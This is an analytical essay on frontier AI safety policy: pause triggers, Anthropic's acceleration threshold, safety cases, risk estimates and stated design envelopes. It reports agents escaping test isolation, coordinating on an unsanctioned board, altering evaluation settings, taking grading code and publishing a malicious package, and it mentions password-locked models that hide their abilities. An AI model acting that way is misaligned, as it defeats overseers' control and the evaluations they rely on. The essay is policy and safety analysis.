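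A trigger shared by all the companies would reduce the problem. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* noted that there was no way for companies to confirm that their rivals had stopped (detection), no agreed definition of "too fast" (trigger), and no body with the standing to call a pause (authority).

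OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a possible trigger in November. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and none would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's own loss curve. He considered loss an excellent research tool but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

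Loss is attractive because a developer can calculate it directly, without experts having to guess how much a model would help a criminal. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn much of what makes them useful for coding and research. A company could therefore make a model considerably more dangerous without moving closer to the limit, so loss would work best as one of several triggers.

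### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies got out of their test environments and in some cases broke into real systems (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). These incidents show how well the companies had prepared for isolation to fail.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, during a cybersecurity evaluation that assumed the agents were isolated from each other and from the outside world. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. A separate assumption failed on 19 July. According to an OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195*, five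 agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

The agents' access to the research computers is especially worrying because a developer relies on evaluations to tell whether a model is inside its envelope. If the model can change the settings, the developer may lose that evidence just when the model has left the envelope.

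Detection was the weakest part of OpenAI's preparation. The company underestimated the model's ability and relied on that estimate to justify both the isolation and the decision not to run the usual monitoring, so the two layers failed together. It introduced new monitoring rules and rewrote its safety framework only after the event. California sued the company on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state considered the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

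The four Claude incidents, which Anthropic disclosed between 30 July and 9 September, had a simpler cause. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models broke into real outside systems, and in one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

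The models found evidence that their surroundings were real, but they discounted it and carried on with their tasks. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned and reckless, though it found no attempt at concealment. A model that stopped to ask would have helped Anthropic discover that the network was open. Since these models did not, Anthropic needed a check outside the model, such as the simple program that tests the barrier every minute.

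The incidents require different remedies. OpenAI's agents defeated barriers the company relied on, so it needed stronger barriers and a better estimate of what the agents could do. In Anthropic's tests, the barrier was not working as staff believed, and the connection would have stayed open even if they had estimated Claude's ability perfectly. A plan that assumes isolation has been lost covers both cases, because the alarm and the first hour's response are the same.

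Anthropic's published assessment and METR's investigation are also valuable because other companies can learn from them. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power build their lists of hazards partly from other companies' accidents. Several AI companies made similar assumptions about isolation in the same summer, so each could probably have learned from the first incident if it had received the details quickly enough.

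### After Anthropic met its threshold

Zinner compared the versions of Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, and removed the line stating that no current model exceeded it.

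The announcement left it unclear what had to happen next. A system card dated the day before said that Anthropic did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements can both be true because the system card was about a single model, while the announcement was about the company's future progress. But several of the policy's requirements, such as outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, apply when a particular model is highly capable. If a trend meets the threshold, it is hard to tell which model should trigger them. The filing said only that Anthropic was still evaluating the implications and would publish more.

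The policy did include planned responses for this threshold. Anthropic would pursue ambitious security research, examine its models systematically for signs of misalignment, and keep logs of all critical AI development, using other AI systems to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It would also make its own search for jailbreaks more effective than its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* recorded the jailbreak project as complete on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule and five weeks before the company declared the threshold met. The company had compared an automated system with bug bounties that ran from April to September. Responses should be ready before a threshold is met, and the other projects should be judged by the same standard.

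None of these responses was a delay, but Anthropic announced several delays on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive proposed laws to slow AI development and described steps the company was taking voluntarily:

- It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment.
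- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.
- It limited the internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.
- It would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable.

Amodei gave reasons other than the threshold for the delays. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He added that the pretraining delay was not due to any safety or security incident.

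Anthropic therefore did more than its written commitments required, which supports its claim that it would consider pausing in other cases. It also means outsiders could not have predicted the response from the policy. Amodei said the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but another company could not easily copy a standard that depends on Anthropic's satisfaction.

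The six-week delay is substantial in commercial terms because, as Amodei pointed out, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is less substantial as a safety margin. In six weeks, effective compute would grow 1.3-fold at a rate of ninefold a year, or 1.7-fold at a rate of 81-fold a year, compared with Anthropic's original sixfold buffer.

The company may also have been late. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, at least 118 days before the filing. At the same two growth rates, effective compute would have doubled or quadrupled in that time. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by 15 July. Still, a plan that starts when people agree that a threshold has been crossed needs enough margin to cover months of disagreement.

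EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic was already working on a policy about the speed of research. If the framework specifies what will happen at each stage of acceleration, it could supply the fixed response that was missing in November.

### When several safeguards fail together

A plan for exceedance usually assumes that some safeguards still work. Dung and Mai questioned this assumption in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). They compared seven AI safety techniques with seven conditions in which such techniques might fail, and found that the failures often overlapped. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all said they intend to use defence in depth, which depends on the layers failing for different reasons.

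A small overlap in when safeguards fail makes a large difference to how often they all fail together. Suppose each safeguard fails in 10% of dangerous situations. In one case, the failures are independent. In the other, 1% of dangerous situations defeat every safeguard at once, and the remaining failures are independent.

| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a 1% shared cause |
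|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

A fourth safeguard makes the system ten times safer if failures are independent, but it makes almost no difference with the shared cause. In that case, a developer that assumed independence would underestimate the risk a hundredfold. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly warned that although adding different backup systems almost certainly improves reliability, engineers find it very hard to calculate by how much.

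For AI, the obvious shared cause of failure is the model itself, since copies that monitor each other may all have the same harmful aim. In the Hugging Face incident, more than half of the agents on the message board joined the attack, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on similar agents to supervise each other.

The table's 1% is also not a fixed property of the safeguards, because an attacker or a misaligned model can look for situations that defeat all of them.

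This is a strong objection to counting layers, but it doesn't make layers useless. At Fukushima, the only generator in service that survived was air-cooled, so it did not need the seawater pumps that the tsunami destroyed. Liu noted that it also stood on higher ground. The corresponding safeguards for AI don't depend on a model's good behaviour or judgement, such as a physical limit on network capacity, a separate program that enforces spending limits, or a person who holds the only key. People and ordinary programs have their own faults, but they are less likely to have the same faults as the model.

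### Harms that leave no time to respond

An emergency response helps only if responders can detect the problem, decide what to do and act before the harm becomes permanent. The time they have varies greatly from one AI harm to another.

| Event | Time before the harm is permanent | Does a one-hour response help? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies 2 terabytes of weights over a 1-megabit link | About six months | Yes |
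| A thief copies them over a 10-gigabit link | About 27 minutes | No |
| A model gives a user the missing step for a weapon | Seconds | Only if the authorities can stop the user later |
| A developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model | Until someone downloads them | No |

The first two rows involve the same theft, but the slow link gives defenders time to notice it. Bloomfield and Rushby listed the loss of secret information among the harms a system can't recover from, so delaying the loss is often the most useful thing an engineer can do.

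Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from misaligned models used inside the company. It describes both monitoring that examines a model's actions afterwards and controls that can block an action before it takes effect. Monitoring afterwards may be adequate when a model inserts bad code that staff can remove. For irreversible actions, the developer needs to be able to block them and has to accept that some legitimate work will wait for approval.

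Some harms can't be reliably slowed or blocked once a model is in use. Nuclear engineers call comparable accidents "practically eliminated" conditions, and have to show that they won't happen rather than plan a response to them. An AI developer could do the same for a few harms. Before releasing a model's weights, for example, it would have to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability and that users couldn't easily add it. If the developer can't show this, it should keep the weights private, because no emergency plan can recover them after release.

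Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate, could take away response time more gradually. Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to preserve some of it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He imagined that the most dangerous stage might be six generations of models away, in which case the waits would add up to only 84 days.

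The wait has more effect as progress speeds up. An extra 14 days slows the cycle by about 7% if a new generation takes six months, and by about a third if it takes one month. Both figures assume that research stops during the wait, but Anthropic can keep using its older models, so the real effect would be smaller.

Two weeks is also a short time for outsiders to examine a model. METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic took eleven weeks, though it covered the whole company's research rather than one model. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cited a Reuters report that Amodei himself wanted the law to require a longer period of 60 to 90 days. Over six generations this would add 12 to 18 months and give evaluators a realistic chance of finding a problem before each model began to help design its successor.

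According to Johnson, Amodei also suggested that Congress could let a federal centre decide when a pause in training is warranted. The centre would have the authority that companies lack over each other, but only within the United States. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project therefore wanted an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations for an international agreement. Amodei considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

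People disagree about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. A response plan can't settle that, but it can specify how much time each response needs. If a developer needs 60 days to test a model and its next model will be ready to take over research in 30 days, the developer would have to slow down without waiting for a warning.

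## Do stated envelopes lead to better decisions than case-by-case safety arguments?

A response plan starts when someone recognises that a model has left its envelope, so the developer must have stated one first. Many researchers would justify safeguards differently. Some want a structured safety argument, called a safety case, for each model. Others want developers to estimate the total risk from a model and compare it with a limit.

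### Three ways to justify the same safeguard

Suppose a company wants to release a model that could help criminals break into hospital networks. The company relies on a filter and a monitor to prevent this.

With a stated envelope, the company specifies the strongest attacker it plans for, such as ten professionals with ordinary accounts and publicly available tools. It then hires a team like that and checks whether the safeguards stop them.

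In a safety case, the company starts by claiming that the model won't cause a serious attack on a hospital. It breaks this into smaller claims, such as that the filter blocks harmful requests and that staff ban repeat offenders. It gives evidence for each and lists "defeaters", which are facts that would undermine the argument.

With a risk estimate, the company works out how often attacks would succeed. If 200 criminals try each year, 5% of them get past the safeguards, and 10% of those go on to break into a hospital, the company should expect one break-in a year. The model fails if the limit is one break-in a decade.

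| Method | Evidence it needs | Who can check it | How it fails when knowledge is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated envelope | A list of worst cases, and tests of the safeguards against each | Anyone can read a published list; testers with access can repeat the tests | The event that happens isn't on the list |
| Safety case | Support for every step of an argument, from tests, design records or proofs | Specialists who can see the evidence | A persuasive argument hides a missing step |
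| Total risk estimate | The likelihood and damage of each route to harm | People able to make their own estimates | Guesses look like measurements, and forgotten routes count as zero |

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine pass-or-fail requirements with probabilities. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. Nuclear regulators came to rely more on probabilities after the Three Mile Island accident, a chain of failures and errors that was not on their fixed list of accidents.

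The US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight is the strictest of the five. It certifies boats on measurements, tests and inspections alone, and excludes estimated probabilities because nobody can verify them. Engineers have estimated probabilities for new submarine equipment with no track record, such as lithium-ion batteries, but to improve the design. AI models have no long track record either, so this is a sensible precedent for using estimates to improve a model but not to decide whether to release it.

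### Limits that go unstated

Safety cases and risk estimates also depend on an envelope. The British military definition, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, requires a safety case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns the nuclear industry's method of estimating risk into a workbook for AI. It requires assessors to record how people will use the model, which safeguards are in place and what period the estimate covers.

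However, the limits can easily get lost in a long argument. Touzet and colleagues describe a common technique called substitution, in which the writer of a safety case replaces an untestable claim with a related, testable one. For example, a company can't test whether its model would ever help someone break into a hospital's network, so it shows that the model fails 40 hacking exercises. If each exercise lasts two hours and allows no outside tools, those conditions are the real envelope. An attacker with a week and better software is outside it, but a reader who sees only the main claim would not know this.

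A risk estimate can do one thing that an envelope can't, which is to count the danger outside it. Let *q* be the chance that conditions go beyond the envelope in a given year, *a* the chance of a serious failure in a year when they stay inside, and *b* the chance when they don't. The total chance of a serious failure is

(1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*.

If *q* is 2%, *a* is 0.1% and *b* is 50%, the total is about 1.1%, and nine tenths of it comes from outside the envelope. Making the safeguards twice as reliable inside the envelope would lower the total only to 1.05%. A developer in this position could pass every test in its design basis and still neglect most of the risk. Nobody knows *q* for AI, but a developer can't estimate it without first stating its envelope.

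### What outsiders can see

The best argument for stating an envelope is that other people can find the gaps in it. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, gives a good example. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 left out the danger of highly persuasive models because the company didn't yet understand it well enough. The same policy promised a compelling case that no threat left unexamined posed a substantial risk. The paper points out that persuasion was an obvious counterexample. It also praises Anthropic for admitting the gap, and its criticism could be precise only because the company had written the gap down.

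They reacted similarly to OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, which allowed the company to keep developing models it still rated "high" risk after adding safeguards. They thought this allowed far too much risk, but was better than stating no limit.

A written limit also makes a crossing harder to deny, though it helps little if it is too vague to test. Anthropic had a written threshold for automated AI research, and the company and METR still disagreed about whether its models had crossed it. It would be much harder to dispute whether a hired team got past a filter.

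A developer can also write an envelope before it trains a model, when it has less to lose from a strict one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises AI researchers for mostly writing safety cases after development, to show that a finished model doesn't behave badly in tests. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and testing is only one part of that process. A proper safety case would cover the choice of training data and methods, the safeguards added later, and monitoring until the developer retires the model.

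The paper also found that some AI safety cases were weak as arguments. One template cited evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but didn't explain why the evidence justified the claim. More broadly, the paper argues that researchers recommend safety cases for AI because of their success in dangerous industries, but that this reason no longer applies if researchers adopt the name without the methods.

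Borrowing the term "design basis" for AI can mislead, because its reputation comes from nuclear reactors with conservative assumptions, periodic reviews and a regulator who can refuse a licence. A company doesn't gain any of these by publishing a list of scenarios and calling it a design basis.

### Reasons not to declare a crossing

Written limits give a developer an incentive to overlook when it crosses them, as Anthropic's old promise to pause did. GovAI reported that Anthropic gave this incentive as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy in 2026, because it could have misled the public about the risk.

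An escape clause can still leave a developer with a reason to understate risk. GovAI considered what would have happened if Anthropic had retained its promise to pause and then used the exception that let it continue if competitors were careless. The company would have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the existing risk, even if they added a lot.

But this incentive comes from the consequences of a crossing, so it also affects the other two methods. The company in the hospital example estimated one break-in a year against a limit of one a decade. If it assumes 100 criminals will try instead of 200, and 1% will get past the safeguards instead of 5%, the estimate falls to one a decade. An outsider would struggle to prove either change wrong. A test in which ten hired professionals got through is much harder to explain away, so a testable envelope probably resists this pressure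 better than an estimate does.

Companies can also cheat on tests. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for American regulation of frontier models, describes how Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests and how Boeing persuaded the aviation regulator to exempt the 737 MAX from a requirement. Researchers have shown that AI developers could cheat in a new way, by "password-locking" a model so that it imitates a weaker one until someone enters the password. A regulator could then test what looks like a harmless model while the company's own staff use its full abilities.

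The proposal also identifies an incentive for developers to be honest. Frontier models become outdated so quickly that a developer soon has to return to the regulator with a new one, and a company caught cheating could face slower and stricter approval. Boeing had less of this incentive because an aircraft maker can sell the same design for decades. The incentive would help only where a regulator can withhold approval.

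### Meeting the standard instead of looking for danger

A fixed list can also narrow what engineers look for. According to Touzet and colleagues, aviation authorities moved away from relying mainly on compliance with design rules from the late 1990s, because they had found that compliance did not prevent accidents arising from complicated interactions between people, procedures and technology. Companies now have to search for and manage hazards themselves. Regulators kept the strict design rules, including the one about losing an engine, which suggests that they saw the rules as insufficient but still useful.

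Safety cases have an equally bad form of this problem. Engineers call it "paper safety" when a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to confirm what everyone already wanted to do. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, whose criticism Touzet and colleagues discuss, argued that people who set out to prove a system safe will focus on evidence that it is. She thought they would do better to try to show that it is unsafe. An envelope suits this approach because it is a specific claim that a tester can be paid to break.

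Safety arguments also become less reliable as they depend on more claims. If a safety case depends on 20 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 82%. Being 99% sure of the whole argument would require being about 99.95% sure of each claim, which is far beyond what current tests of AI models can support. An envelope with 20 assumptions has the same weakness, so it is more useful to set a few simple limits than many complicated ones.

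### Confidence without numbers

Collman and his co-authors, writing for MIRI but expressing their own views, examined the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025 or before. They objected that the format implied more confidence than the companies had justified. Each policy listed dangers the company could foresee and attached tests and safeguards to them, but gave no process for estimating the remaining risk.

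Collman and his co-authors called it a dangerous mistake to treat a test result as the most a model can do. They illustrated this by adding the missing qualifications to the companies' sentences. Where Anthropic wrote that its basic safeguards were appropriate for its current models, they added "we believe". Google DeepMind described protections for models "reaching" a critical level, though it could only know which models it had assessed as reaching it. The changes are small, but they make clear that a test may have missed something.

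They also doubted that a developer can identify the minimum abilities a model needs to cause a particular harm. A model might help someone engineer a pathogen because it has practical laboratory knowledge, can learn almost any skill, or is good at planning and delegating. A capability threshold based on only one of these abilities would miss models that have only the others.

As a remedy, they proposed that companies publish numbers for the total risk they expect, the reliability of their safeguards and the risk they will accept, including an allowance for dangers nobody has thought of. Anthropic has since moved some way towards this. Its risk reports now assess the overall risk and explain why the company decided to proceed, although it has expressed its conclusions in phrases such as "very low".

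It is less clear that numbers would improve decisions. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose co-author Joe Rogero also helped write the MIRI critique, made one of the most detailed attempts to produce them. Their workbook takes assessors through a model's abilities, knowledge and access, and asks how each could cause harm, either because the model is very good at something or because it is bad at it. The assessors then multiply the chances along each route. In a simplified form,

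chance of harm = chance that the ability exists × chance that someone misuses it × chance that the misuse succeeds.

Because precise figures would be misleading, the assessors mostly choose bands that are a factor of ten wide. If each of the three steps has a chance between 1% and 10%, multiplying them gives an overall chance anywhere from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000. A limit of 1 in 100,000 lies inside that range, so a regulator couldn't tell whether the model had passed.

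The workbook's headline figure is the highest risk level that the assessors gave any scenario, rather than a total. This sensibly draws attention to the worst danger by keeping milder scenarios from diluting it, but it hides how the risks add up. If 50 independent scenarios each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9%, but the headline figure still reflects 1 in 1,000. A careful reader could find the problem in a separate table that counts scenarios by likelihood and severity.

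Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledged that different assessors might get different results and that nobody can properly check estimates of rare or unprecedented events, but argued that a documented guess is still better than an unexamined one. A documented guess does seem better for showing where two people disagree or which step a safeguard should target. However, it doesn't justify approving a model because its estimate falls just below a limit.

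### Why the list is so hard to write

Collman and his co-authors have a stronger case when they object that the lists are incomplete. *Certified Safe* shows how serious this problem is for a regulator. It proposes that the American government approve each large model before training and again before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on a "certification basis", a list of requirements with an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a card that would effectively be a design envelope, stating the conditions under which the developer could release the model.

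The proposal rates the obstacles to this scheme as shallow, blurry or deep. It rates the difficulty of quantifying the risk as only blurry, because a regulator may be able to manage without numbers. It rates the difficulty of writing the list as deep and calls it perhaps the most threatening obstacle.

A long list of specific requirements can work. The FAA successfully applies thousands of them to large passenger aircraft, including one that requires an emergency way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated. Regulators could write that rule because people have a good idea of what goes wrong on aircraft. The main problem for AI is that regulators might overlook dangers that nobody has experienced yet. Even a good list might not ensure safety, because several failures could combine or there could be too many threats for any finite list to cover.

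Touzet and colleagues called a fixed list of design basis accidents unworkable for advanced AI because general-purpose models can behave in too many ways and can get around a well-defined boundary, and because nobody can directly test for some of the worst outcomes, such as loss of control. They concluded that researchers urgently need to develop provably safe AI systems, because the probability of the most severe harms must be zero.

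These reasons apply much less to narrow limits, such as the cap on a purchasing agent's spending. A standard of zero is also stricter than the one for reactors, whose operators may leave the rarest earthquakes out of the design basis. Even a mathematical proof would still need an envelope, because it holds only under its assumptions about the computer, the users and the definition of harm.

Safety cases and risk estimates also need a list of dangers, so rejecting envelopes doesn't remove the risk of missing some. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. For these organisations, even an incomplete list would be an improvement, as long as they keep looking for what it leaves out.

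### Who checks the developer

Independent review is the most promising answer to many of these objections, but it has been limited so far. Under Anthropic's rewritten policy, an outside party checks once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. The policy requires outside review of the risk reports themselves only when they contain heavy redactions about a highly capable model. Anthropic argued that no well-established organisations existed to do more. GovAI replied that a commitment to work with such organisations would help to create them, and that in the meantime the company would be assessing its own work. METR has since reviewed parts of two of the reports.

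Reviewers need both access and protection from pressure. The submarine programme keeps design, control of materials, and construction and testing independent enough to check one another. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that assessors make their estimates separately before comparing them, and keep the highest one that survives discussion. *Certified Safe* suggests that the regulator repeat a secret sample of the developer's tests. It also suggests that the law protect employees who report violations, since an employee who defied his supervisors exposed Volkswagen's cheating.

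Reviewers can accomplish more with a stated envelope than with a risk estimate, because they can look for attackers it omits and try to break the safeguards. To review a risk estimate, they have to substitute their own judgement for the developer's, and the two may never agree. This is a good reason to base decisions on tests against a stated envelope where possible, and to use other methods as support.

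The company with the hospital problem could state its assumed attacker and conditions of use on the first page of its safety case. The rest would explain why the safeguards should hold within those limits and what evidence would show otherwise. The company could use rough probabilities to decide which attackers to add next and how much to spend on emergency plans. But if the ten hired professionals get past the safeguards, the company should not be able to justify the release by lowering its estimate of how many criminals will try.
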